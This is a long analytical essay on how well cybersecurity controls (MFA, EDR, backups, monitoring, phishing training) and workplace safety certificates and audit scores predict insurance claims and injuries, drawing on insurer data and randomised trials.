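Protecting administrators shouldn't make a firm less safe. Firms with partial roll-outs may have been larger and more complex, or may have started using MFA after an attack. A less likely explanation is that some firms in the bottom row protected remote logins, which could matter more than protecting administrators. Few firms would require MFA from all remote staff but exempt administrators.

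It could also be chance. With 1,000 firms, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.4 for the administrator ratio of 0.85, and from about 1.0 to 2.2 for the ratio of 1.44 for all three requirements. Chance could easily produce a ratio of 0.85 if the true benefit were small, but it couldn't produce 1.44 if the true ratio were 127.

Most of that difference probably comes from attacks that MFA was never going to stop. If stolen logins cause 31% of events at firms without MFA, and MFA stops 99% of those, the signal strength is:

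1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.31) = 1.44

Coalition's insurance claims suggest that 31% is plausible. Woods estimates that about 60% of Coalition's incidents are funds transfer fraud, in which criminals trick someone into sending them money. They can often do this by posing as a supplier, without logging in to any of the victim's accounts. Another 20% are business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company mailbox, and 20% are ransomware. Stolen logins and missing MFA were the root cause of roughly half the ransomware cases, and most of the rest came from unpatched flaws. If stolen logins also caused every case of business email compromise, they would account for about 30% of all incidents.

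The close match is partly luck, since Coalition has different clients from Marsh McLennan and many of them already use MFA. But it shows that MFA can protect nearly every account it covers and still prevent less than a third of a firm's incidents, so an insurer that based its discount on the 99% figure would lose money.

The type of MFA seems to matter too. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine website, stops criminals from tricking someone into handing over a code. In Marsh McLennan's 2025 study, firms that used it were 9% less likely to be breached than firms with other kinds. A difference this small could easily arise because the firms using it are better managed. It could also understate the benefit, because some firms issue secure keys but still accept weaker methods as a fallback. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which summarises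 a meeting of forensics firms and law enforcement, warns that attackers exploit text messages, email codes and older login methods that a firm has left active.

### EDR on some machines or all of them

In its 2023 questionnaire, Marsh McLennan asked whether a firm operated an early type of EDR, so a firm with the software on a quarter of its computers could answer yes. For its 2025 study, the company also looked at coverage. It reports that each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a further 10% decrease in breach likelihood. If these decreases compound, a firm with EDR on all its computers would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than one with EDR on only a quarter (1 − 0.9³).

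Help Net Security reports that firms that set EDR to block attacks also had fewer breaches, but it gives no figure. This fits the case of the company that had EDR on every machine but left it in learning mode.

A graded result like this is somewhat better evidence of causation than a yes-or-no comparison, because if EDR did nothing, some other factor would have to rise along with coverage to explain the result. Good management could be that factor. A firm needs an accurate list of its computers and enough IT staff to finish a roll-out, and both would also help it install patches on time. The published figures do not adjust for differences in management.

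They also don't show whether covering the last quarter of a firm's computers matters more than covering the first. It might, because an intruder who finds one unmonitored machine can use it to attack the others. Full coverage had the best results in the study, but that would also happen if each step up in coverage brought the same 10% improvement.

EDR can reduce the frequency of incidents by blocking attacks at the start, and their severity by alerting staff before an attack spreads. Breach likelihood reflects only the first benefit. Both depend on the software staying on, and NetDiligence reports that attackers increasingly disable EDR early in an incident. A firm's coverage figure from the day before an attack may therefore overstate its protection.

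### Backups that exist and backups that work

Researchers studying backups have mostly asked whether they help victims avoid paying a ransom. Arete, which helps companies respond to ransomware, provided records of 1,288 cases for Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*. Victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them, to within statistical error. But *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that victims who were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, against 84% for those who were not. Those able to recover also paid a smaller share of the original demand, 38% against 54%.

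Woods and Seymour call the result somewhat tautological, since a firm that can restore its files has less need for the criminals' key. Better management may also explain part, perhaps much, of the 19-point gap between victims who could recover and those who couldn't, since it probably explains why victims with MFA in the same study were 12 points less likely to pay.

Dutch police records show the same pattern in more detail. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, analysed 353 attacks that victim organisations had reported to the police. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, added later reports and cases from an incident response company. The samples overlap, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

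| Victim's backups | Paid, 2022 study | Paid, *Ransomware Economics* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 27% (28 of 104) |
| Had backups, restored nothing | 48% | 58% (45 of 78) |
| Restored some data | 16% | 28% (24 of 87) |
| Restored everything | 6% | 11% (13 of 122) |

If we combine all the victims in the larger study who had any kind of backup, 82 of 287 (29%) paid, compared with 27% of victims with none. Knowing only whether a victim had a backup would therefore have been little help in predicting who paid. Fewer than half of the 287 could restore everything, and 78 could restore nothing.

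Victims with backups they couldn't restore paid the ransom twice as often as victims with no backups. Meurs and colleagues suggest that firms with valuable data are more likely to keep backups and more willing to pay when the backups fail. The amounts fit this explanation. Among victims who paid, those without backups paid about €51,000 on average, while those with backups they couldn't restore paid about €361,000.

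The researchers also adjusted for factors such as revenue, insurance and data theft, and found that victims with fully recoverable backups had about 27 times lower odds of paying than victims with none. University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), an account of Meurs's dissertation, describes this as "27 times less likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. For a victim with a 27% chance of paying, 27 times lower odds means a chance of about 1.35%, which is 20 times lower. The unadjusted rates of 27% and 11% differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the 27-fold difference in odds depends heavily on the model.

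Whether backups survive also depends on the attacker. Campus Technology's *Only Half of Ransomware-Compromised Data Will Be Recovered* (2024) describes a survey by Veeam, a backup vendor, in which attackers tried to reach the victim's backups in 96% of attacks. A skilled attacker who destroys the backups may also steal more data and negotiate harder. Some of the difference between victims whose backups worked and those whose backups failed may therefore be due to differences between their attackers.

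Even working backups limit only part of the cost, because criminals can still threaten to publish stolen data. Among victims who paid, those whose data was stolen paid about 4.4 times as much as those whose data wasn't, after adjustment, while having recoverable backups made no clear difference to the amount. Whether a victim paid is also an imperfect measure of severity. In the 2022 study, Meurs and colleagues found no clear link between paying and the total loss victims reported, although victims often estimated that loss only a couple of weeks after the attack.

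Backups barely change the yearly risk of an attack, which the University of Twente puts at 1.3% for Dutch companies with more than 250 employees.

### Why more logging can look worse

In Marsh McLennan's 2023 study, a question about whether firms had a basic security operations centre had a signal strength of 2.19. To qualify, the centre had to set alert thresholds and use software that collects activity records from across the network and flags suspicious ones. A second question, about additional capabilities including round-the-clock staffing, active threat intelligence and the ability to contain an attack, had a signal strength of only 1.56.

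Firms with only basic monitoring count as a "no" on the second question. If basic monitoring works, they make the "no" group look safer and reduce the ratio. These numbers therefore don't mean that firms with more monitoring had more events than firms with basic monitoring.

The two groups also barely differ. According to Marsh McLennan, 88% of firms had basic monitoring and 85% had the additional capabilities. In a group of 1,000 firms with 96 events, the published ratios imply about 22 events among the 120 firms without basic monitoring, and about 21 among the 150 without the additional capabilities. If the 150 include all of the 120, the other 30 firms had essentially no events. (The slight mismatch could come from rounding or inconsistent answers.)

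If those 30 firms had events at the same rate as firms with basic monitoring, we would expect two or three events among them. The chance of seeing none would be about 7%, so luck could explain most of the drop from 2.19 to 1.56 in a sample of this size. Luck would be a less convincing explanation if the real sample were much larger.

Detection bias may also have lowered the ratio, because the event records included incidents that caused no insured loss. A team that watches the network all night may report more of these, even if it stops attacks before they become expensive.

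In the 2025 study, firms with round-the-clock operations, threat intelligence and continuous improvement had substantially stronger results than firms with basic monitoring, Risk & Insurance reports. Firms that regularly adjusted their alert rules also did better than those that did not, according to Help Net Security. Neither account gives the size of these differences.

The evidence on severity is similar. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* includes an IBM study of data breaches in which all four of the monitoring practices it examined were associated with lower costs. That comparison doesn't show whether monitoring reduced the costs or whether better-run firms did more monitoring.

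### Phishing training in randomised trials

Training is easier to test in a randomised trial than MFA or backups, because researchers can assign it to individual employees rather than whole companies. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months in 2023, the provider sent mock phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom it had randomly divided into five groups. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. Those who clicked it in the fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

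The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), which was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

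A reduction of this size does even less for a firm as a whole, because an attacker may need only one employee to click. Averaged across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked. If 20 employees receive the same email and decide independently, lowering each person's chance of clicking from 13.8% to 12.1% reduces the chance that at least one of them clicks from 95% to 92%.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than others in the interactive groups. This could be a selection effect, because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues think the training probably helped, since employees who completed a static page showed no such improvement. But finishing an interactive session meant answering every question,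 so the employees who did may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The hospital system also required an annual security course, which was not randomised. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it months earlier or were overdue. Every employee in the trial had been assigned the course at some point, so this shows only that recent training was no better than old training.

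Other randomised trials also found little or no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees clicked more often than the control group. A smaller follow-up found a slight benefit, but an email warning of consequences worked just as well. A trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference.

Training looks much more effective in comparisons between firms than in the trials. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 study, mock phishing emails had a signal strength of 1.76, which means 43% fewer events. A Korean study of 7,089 organisations also found fewer incidents at those that spent more time on training. The trials suggest that much of this advantage comes from other differences between the firms.

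These results don't settle the question completely, because the control group in San Diego also received the mock emails. The trial tested the training page, while Marsh McLennan asked whether firms sent mock emails at all. Repeated tests might keep employees alert even without training, which would fit the finding that a warning worked as well as a lesson. A click also doesn't always lead to an incident, since EDR or MFA may stop the attack.

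Advanced training might work better. Woods told Team Cymru that it appears to have reduced claims at Coalition, giving the example of teaching staff about the risks of installing remote management software. But "advanced" has no clear definition, so insurers can't yet ask about it on a form.

### Which details an outsider can check

Some of the details that matter are easy to obtain from a firm's own systems, while others require a test.

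| Control | Useful evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Exported login settings showing which accounts are exempt and which methods still work | Systems outside the central login service |
| EDR | List of monitored machines and their blocking settings, compared with an independent inventory | Machines on neither list, or EDR that an intruder switches off |
| Backups | Date, scope and duration of the last full restore | Copies that an intruder could reach and delete |
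| Logging | Staff's response to a planted alert outside office hours | Attacks that never trigger an alert |
| Phishing training | Click rates on emails chosen by the assessor | Whether fewer clicks mean fewer incidents |

An assessor should be most suspicious of figures when the firm can choose how to produce them. A firm that sent only fake password emails like those in San Diego could report a click rate of 2%, while an equally vulnerable firm that used the vacation email would report 31%. Coverage figures have a similar weakness. A report of EDR on 100% of known machines may omit a forgotten server, so the assessor needs a second list of machines from another source, such as the firm's network or purchase records.

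Exported settings are easy to collect, and an insurer could ask for them again during the policy to see whether they had changed. Restores and planted alerts take more work. A small firm might reasonably restore one important system each year and show the insurer the result, while a staged intrusion would make sense mainly for large clients.

These tests also go beyond process-based assurance. A written backup policy shows what a firm intends to do, and a list of backup files shows that it has made copies. Restoring the files shows whether the firm can recover, at least on the day of the test and with no attacker interfering.

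## Do safety certificates and audit scores predict accidents?

Auditors have scored employers' safety procedures since at least 1970, decades before insurers sold cyber insurance. Many countries also require employers to report injuries, so researchers can compare the scores with later injuries.

The auditors assess a firm's safety management system, which Bigelow and Robson (2005) describe in *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* as a continuous cycle of planning, carrying out, evaluating and improving safety work. In practice, the firm lists its hazards, makes someone responsible for each, trains its staff, investigates accidents and changes procedures that fail.

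For years the main international standard for safety management systems was OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports that firms held 56,251 certificates worldwide by 2009. To be certified, a firm had to identify its hazards, assess the risks, set up controls, measure whether they worked and pass an independent audit. ISO 45001, which is very similar, replaced the standard in 2018.

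Neither standard sets a maximum injury rate. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee responsible for ISO 45001, says in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022) that certification does not require any particular level of safety performance. A foundry with many injuries can therefore hold a certificate as long as it records them, investigates them and plans to reduce them.

A certificate may not show that a firm uses its safety management system. *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety …* (Hedlund, 2014) describes a fatal accident at a Swedish plant just after the certifier DNV had approved the plant's management system. Labour inspectors blamed systematic mistakes by management. DNV replied that it had certified only that the system existed, not that the plant followed it.

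### Fewer injuries at certified American workplaces

The best evidence for certificates comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, obtained records from some of the world's largest certification bodies and matched them with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to respond. Its figures cover individual workplaces, which helps because a company may certify one factory and not another.

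Safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate. Citing an earlier version of the paper, Cottam reports that each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of certification within the next two years, and each additional case that caused lost work time with 36% lower odds. This selection effect would exaggerate the benefit of certification in a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces.

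To deal with this, Viswanathan and colleagues first used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had been about as likely to certify, judging by its characteristics. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's rate changed. The invented figures below show why the change is more informative than the final rates.

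| Injuries per 100 workers a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Similar workplaces without a certificate | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The rate at the uncertified workplaces fell by 10%. If the rate at the certified workplaces had fallen by the same percentage, it would have dropped from 5.0 to 4.5. It dropped to 3.6, which is 20% lower than 4.5. The gap between the two groups in the last column is larger, at 33%, because the certified workplaces were already safer at the start.

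In the real data, certification was followed by 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than expected, and by 24% fewer cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work. The selection effect is also useful to a company choosing a supplier, since the company benefits whether the supplier was safe before it certified or became safe afterwards.

The method controls for lasting differences between workplaces, but not for changes that happen at the same time as certification. If a new manager applies for a certificate and also replaces the old machines, the certificate's estimated effect will include the effect of the new machines.

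Matching can also create a false improvement. Suppose certified workplaces have a true average of four injuries a year and other workplaces have six. If a researcher pairs a certified workplace that had four injuries with an uncertified one that also had four, the uncertified one probably had fewer injuries than usual that year. Its count will tend to rise back towards six, and its certified partner will seem to have improved by comparison. The error is larger if the matching relies heavily on past injuries, and smaller if it averages them over several years.

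BSI, which wrote the standard and sells certification, has been less careful with the result. *Prioritizing people* (2022) says the analysis included roughly 300 certified workplaces and that the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation's growth and development as a whole. The researchers had measured injuries, not growth or development.

### Danish workplaces were safer beforehand

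A Danish study with more certified workplaces found the same selection effect but no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used a national register of accidents between 2010 and 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that obtained a certificate with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The certified group's risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after.

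Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that either safer workplaces chose to certify or workplaces became safer while preparing for the audit. The timing favours the first explanation. Lo and colleagues put the usual preparation time at 6 to 18 months, so most workplaces would not have started preparing two years before the audit.

The Danish result doesn't rule out a small benefit. If we treat the before and after estimates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 18% fewer severe accidents to 18% more. That range easily includes a 10% reduction but narrowly excludes the 20% reduction found in the American study.

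Lo and colleagues suggest why certified firms start out safer. They studied 211 publicly listed American manufacturers and measured safety by violations of safety rules. Two years before certification, these firms had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 across their industries. But other firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries had about as few violations without seeking a certificate. A certificate may therefore partly be a sign that a firm is profitable and well run, which an outsider could also learn from its accounts.

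The certified manufacturers then improved more than the comparison firms up to the year of certification. However, violations are a weak substitute for injuries because they depend on how often inspectors visit and what they look for. Lo and colleagues also had to treat a whole company as certified from its first certificate, even if that certificate covered only one factory.

### Dangerous industries certify more often

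In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) found a much weaker relationship in Spain. They used a government survey in which managers at 5,147 organisations reported their organisations' accidents over the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified (1,898 organisations) | Not certified (3,249) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
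| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and the certified organisations had the higher rate. But these figures are averages of each organisation's rate, so a single death at a very small firm can raise the average considerably. One death at a certified firm with five employees would add about 0.1 to the certified average, and five or six such deaths would account for the whole gap.

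Certification on its own explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in accident rates. Adding industry and size raised this to 4.8% for minor accidents and 0.3% for serious ones. An outsider therefore learns very little about a firm's accident rate from knowing whether it has a certificate. As with the web-hosting companies, though, a low percentage doesn't rule out a large average difference between firms with and without certificates.

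Certificates were also more common in industries with higher minor accident rates. In construction, 45% of organisations said they were certified, and there were about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, the figures were 29% and about 18. Across 51 narrower industries, the correlation between the share of certified organisations and the minor accident rate was 0.63.

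This is confounding by exposure, which also makes security controls look less effective in surveys of firms. Within construction, though, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 186 at other firms. Certified organisations had fewer minor accidents in eight of the twelve broad industries, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. When Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues adjusted for industry, the association between certification and fewer minor accidents became stronger and statistically significant. It weakened slightly when they also adjusted for size, because larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee and were more likely to be certified.

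The researchers suggest that firms in dangerous industries face pressure to look responsible and that many adopt the standard symbolically. They may be right, but firms with more hazards also have more reason to want a system for managing them, which would produce the same pattern.

I doubt that all 1,898 organisations had a certificate. Even if all of them had at least 50 employees, they would represent about 35,000 Spanish firms, well over half of the 56,251 certificates that existed worldwide in 2009. The researchers checked answers against other records where they could, but some managers may have confused certification with the safety arrangements that Spanish law required. If so, the "certified" group included many uncertified firms, and the survey would understate any real difference between firms with and without certificates.

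Adjusting for industry can also make an association disappear. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) examines 33 companies and their safety climate, meaning employees' shared perception of how safely people behave at work. Companies with a better climate had fewer injury claims per employee, per hour worked and per dollar of payroll. None of these associations remained after adjustment for the national injury rate in each company's industry.

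One explanation is that offices have both a better climate and fewer injuries than factories, so climate mostly reflected the kind of work a company did. But 33 companies are too few to rule out a real effect. The researchers also warn that they may have adjusted too much. If a whole industry has many injuries because its companies neglect safety, adjusting for industry removes part of the effect of climate. An outsider comparing companies across industries could still use climate to predict injuries, but knowing each company's industry would work as well.

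### Fewer injuries or fewer days off

Two studies have tested Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR) using matching and difference-in-differences. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) covered 14,377 certified firms in Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to …* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) covered 346 in Ontario.

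| Injury rate | Change relative to similar uncertified firms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, lost-time | −14% | −17% to −12% |
| Alberta, disabling | −3% | −6% to 0% |
| Ontario, lost-time | −28% | −37% to −16% |
| Ontario, high-impact | −20% | −34% to −3% |
| Ontario, no lost time | 0% | −8% to +8% |

Accident prevention alone doesn't easily explain why certification in Alberta was associated with 14% fewer lost-time injuries but only 3% fewer disabling injuries. A disabling injury there is one that keeps a worker at home or limits them to lighter duties. Suppose that firms would have had 100 disabling injuries without certification, half of which caused lost time. With certification, they would have 7 fewer lost-time injuries but only 3 fewer disabling injuries in total. The other 4 workers would still get hurt but go back to light duties instead of staying at home,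 which may be good for them but doesn't prevent accidents.

This can't explain the American result, because cases involving restricted work or a change of job fell by 24% there. In Ontario, high-impact injuries also fell, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. But Macpherson and McLeod warn that certified construction firms may have differed from the others in ways they couldn't measure. They found no benefit outside construction.

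A newer Ontario programme has the opposite pattern. Firms in it choose safety topics, complete a plan for each and earn a rebate on their insurance premiums. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms and found 19% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing, excluding COVID-19 claims, but no clear benefit in construction or healthcare. Excluding those claims is reasonable because the programme launched just before the pandemic and was not designed to deal with it, but it changes the overall result. Across all industries, the earlier and later participants had 9% and 11% fewer lost-time injuries without COVID-19 claims, but neither group had a statistically significant reduction when the researchers included them.

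Under-reporting is a more serious problem, because firms usually supply their own injury figures. Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate*, compared three certified and three uncertified Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009. They found no overall reduction in injury rates from certification, and noted that departments may not have reported every injury, perhaps deliberately after certification.

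One of the three certified companies improved greatly, from an average of 15.9 injuries per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But its rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the three years before the certification year. The other two stayed at around 3 or 4. With only six companies, the study could hardly have settled the question. The confidence interval in its main model includes both a fall in injuries of almost 80% after certification and a nearly sevenfold rise.

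Certification can raise or lower the number of injuries a firm reports. Detection bias can make a careful firm look worse because it records more of its injuries, while a firm that has to show improvement has a reason to leave some out. Severe accidents are harder to hide, so the lack of improvement in the Danish data is more worrying for supporters of certification.

The law may explain some of the difference between countries. Employers in the European Union already have a legal duty to assess their risks, whereas American federal law has no general requirement for a safety programme. Certification may therefore change less at a Danish workplace than at an American one. How firms use the standard probably matters as well. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found a small group of certified workplaces that did well on procedures but took few specific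 steps to prevent injuries. They consider this a possible sign of window dressing.

### Workwell: consistent scores that did not predict claims

A certificate only separates firms that have it from those that don't. An audit score should be more informative because it ranks firms by how much of a safety system they have in place. Researchers in Ontario had a good opportunity to test this with Workwell, an audit programme with 122 items grouped into 17 elements of safety management.

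Researchers tested whether audit scores from 1,240 firms between 2007 and 2010 predicted later workers' compensation claims. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more between firms than chance alone would produce. They could not establish that the scores predicted claims, and advised against treating audit scores as leading indicators (early signs of how safe a workplace is) without data to support them.

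Yet the audit looked sound by another common test. Its items fitted the 17 elements they were meant to belong to, and each element had high internal consistency, meaning that firms which met one item in it tended to meet the others. The researchers measured this with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient:

KR-20 = *k*/(*k* − 1) × [1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*²]

Here *k* is the number of items, *p* is the share of firms that meet each item, and *σ*² is the variance of the firms' total scores. Suppose an element has seven items, and half of the firms meet all seven while the other half meet none. Each item adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum, for a total of 1.75. Each firm scores either 0 or 7, so the variance is 12.25. The coefficient is 7/6 × (1 − 1.75/12.25) = 1, the highest possible value. If the items were unrelated, the variance would be 1.75 and the coefficient would be 0. Every Workwell element had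 a coefficient of at least 0.83.

This formula does not include injuries. If the seven items are all documents, a firm that buys a ready-made safety manual will have all seven, and a firm that doesn't may have none. The element would then be perfectly consistent even if nobody on the factory floor had opened the manual. High consistency shows that the items measure something in common, but that could be a firm's skill at paperwork.

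Some audits give the most weight to paperwork. Bigelow and Robson describe one for South African mines that awarded 260 points for having standards and procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for compliance that the auditors observed. The audit had almost 1,000 questions but left out major mining hazards.

Internal consistency also doesn't show whether two auditors would give a firm the same score. Kuusisto compared his own ratings of six American workplaces with those of company staff, using a modified version of an audit from 1970. Agreement ranged from −0.03 to 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score that depends this much on who gives it can't reliably predict injuries.

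### Could Workwell have missed a real effect?

The Workwell result might also reflect noise in the claims. Since one firm's injury count is mostly chance over a short period, even a perfect measure of safety would predict it poorly. The standard formula for this is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. If reliability is 0.83 for the audit score and 0.1 for a firm's yearly claims, a true correlation of 0.3 between audit scores and underlying safety would produce an observed correlation of 0.3 × √(0.83 × 0.1), or about 0.09. Researchers would need about 1,050 firms for an 80% chance of detecting it. Workwell's 1,240 firms would have been just enough, so the study is reasonable evidence against a strong relationship but could have missed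 a weaker one.

In larger datasets, firms with higher COR audit scores had fewer injuries. McLeod's *COR Evaluation Report* found this pattern in Alberta even though scores were bunched close to 100%. In British Columbia, construction firms that scored 96% to 100% had clearly lower injury rates than those that scored the minimum of 80%, according to Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’*. McLeod concludes that the Alberta audits identify firms with a lower risk, but warns against inferring that certification reduced it.

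COR audits may also be better than Workwell's, or may cover a wider range of firms. If an audit programme concentrates on employers with poor records, their risks vary less, which leaves less variation for the scores to predict. The Workwell study shows that someone has to test each audit against injuries before relying on it, and that a well-organised questionnaire with consistent answers may still fail to predict them. It doesn't show that audit scores are useless in general.

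### South Africa's star ratings

South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) rates workplaces from one to five stars. Its auditors score about 300 components, including whether a stack of goods is more than three times as high as its shortest side. Hedlund sent a questionnaire to every South African manufacturer that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999 and received 234 usable replies. The table gives deaths and permanently disabling injuries, which firms are less likely to overlook than minor injuries.

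| Rating | Deaths per 10,000 workers a year | Permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR (award above five stars) | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

Hedlund calls the rating "a sound although imperfect predictor" of injury rates, and the general trend supports this. But the rating reflects past injuries as well as process. To get five stars, a company needs at least 91% on its procedures and no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked, usually over the past year. The injury record could therefore account for some or all of the rating's predictive power.

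The NOSCAR result is even more circular, because companies could compete for the award only if they had had no deaths, and they lost it if they stopped meeting the conditions. The companies without the award had 29 deaths, almost the same as the roughly 32 expected at the national rate for manufacturing.

The rated companies had 107 permanently disabling injuries, 74% fewer than the 419 expected. This gap is too large to be chance, but the companies reported their own figures, and those with few stars were less likely to reply. Deaths were only 23% lower than expected, which is suspicious because a death is much harder to leave out. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate or that fatal accidents may have different causes.

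Companies could also avoid an audit at an inconvenient time. About a third of those in the survey lacked a full three years of audits, often because of a merger or a move. But Hedlund, who had also observed NOSA audits in person, describes a safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths were more than a year old. This worked because the auditors asked only about the previous 365 days.

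Some companies may have deceived the auditors more directly. In the survey, 72% of respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor. But those who thought they could were more likely to admit that safety came second when they were busy, and their star ratings were not clearly lower. Hedlund points out that the companies paid the auditors, who could impose few sanctions and had no interest in losing a client.

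High ratings can also become so common that they no longer distinguish between workplaces. Bigelow and Robson report that by 1986, 58% of the South African mines in a similar scheme had five stars and another 27% had four. Some five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. A study of 33 mines found no significant correlation between stars and either deaths or injuries, but a correlation would have been hard to detect with so few mines and most of the ratings at the top.

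### Inspections chosen at random

The study with the strongest design in this field examined government inspections. *OSHA Inspections* (2012), an article about the research, explains that California's safety regulator had been choosing some of its inspections at random. This amounted to an experiment, which David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, analysed with other researchers.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

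Random choice removed the selection effect and made a new manager or a lucky year equally likely in both groups. The 9.4% figure is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the 20% reduction after OHSAS 18001 certification, although it is smaller. Two researchers worked on both studies.

But the study tests inspection and enforcement, not certificates. A government inspector arrives whether or not the firm wants a visit, looks at the workplace itself and can order changes or impose a fine, while a certification auditor comes at the firm's invitation and can at worst withhold a certificate. The benefit of random inspections therefore doesn't show that voluntary audits have the same benefit. The study also didn't test whether workplaces that did well in their inspection had fewer injuries later, which an insurer or buyer would need to know to use inspection results to predict injuries.

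A regulator could test certificates in the same way, by offering to pay for certification at workplaces chosen by lottery and then comparing all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never finished the process. Random assignment is practical in this field. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes a randomised trial of safety consultations and inspections at Ontario manufacturers. The main obstacle would be size, because a trial would need many hundreds of workplaces to detect an effect as small as the one Levine and colleagues found, and far more to detect an effect on deaths.

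## What happens to the signal once a control is required?

Most studies of controls compare firms that chose to adopt them with firms that did not. Since about 2021, many firms have had less choice, because insurers turn away applicants without MFA or EDR. Once insurers require a control, it can stop predicting claims even if it works as well as before, because nearly all insured firms report having it. It can also stop predicting them because some firms only say they have it, or because attackers find a way around it.

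### When almost every firm has the control

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Those with a certain control have a 3% chance of a claim each year, those without it have a 6% chance, and the control causes the whole difference.

| Firms with the control | Claims from firms with it | Claims from firms without it | Share of claims from firms without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 30 | 67% |
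| 90% | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 1.2 | 4% |

If *a* is the share of firms with the control, the last column is 2(1 − *a*) ÷ (2 − *a*).

The relative risk is 2 in every row, but the question becomes less useful to the insurer as adoption rises. At 50% adoption, the average firm has a 4.5% risk, and a "yes" lowers the insurer's estimate by a third, to 3%. At 98%, the average risk is 3.06%, so a "yes" barely lowers the estimate. A "no" roughly doubles it, but only 20 of the 1,000 firms give that answer.

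The difference also becomes harder to detect as adoption rises. Researchers would need about 1,500 firms for an 80% chance of detecting it when 50% of firms have the control, and about 25,000 when 98% do. A study of a few thousand firms could find a clear link one year and none a few years later, even though the control worked equally well throughout.

MFA may have reached this point. Risk & Insurance reports that adoption was approaching 90% to 100% in Marsh McLennan's 2025 study, and Help Net Security reports that this has made MFA less of a differentiator. EDR is approaching the same point, with adoption rising from 82% in 2023 to 91% in 2025. If EDR's signal strength stayed at 2.23, the share of events at firms without it would have fallen from 33% to 18%.

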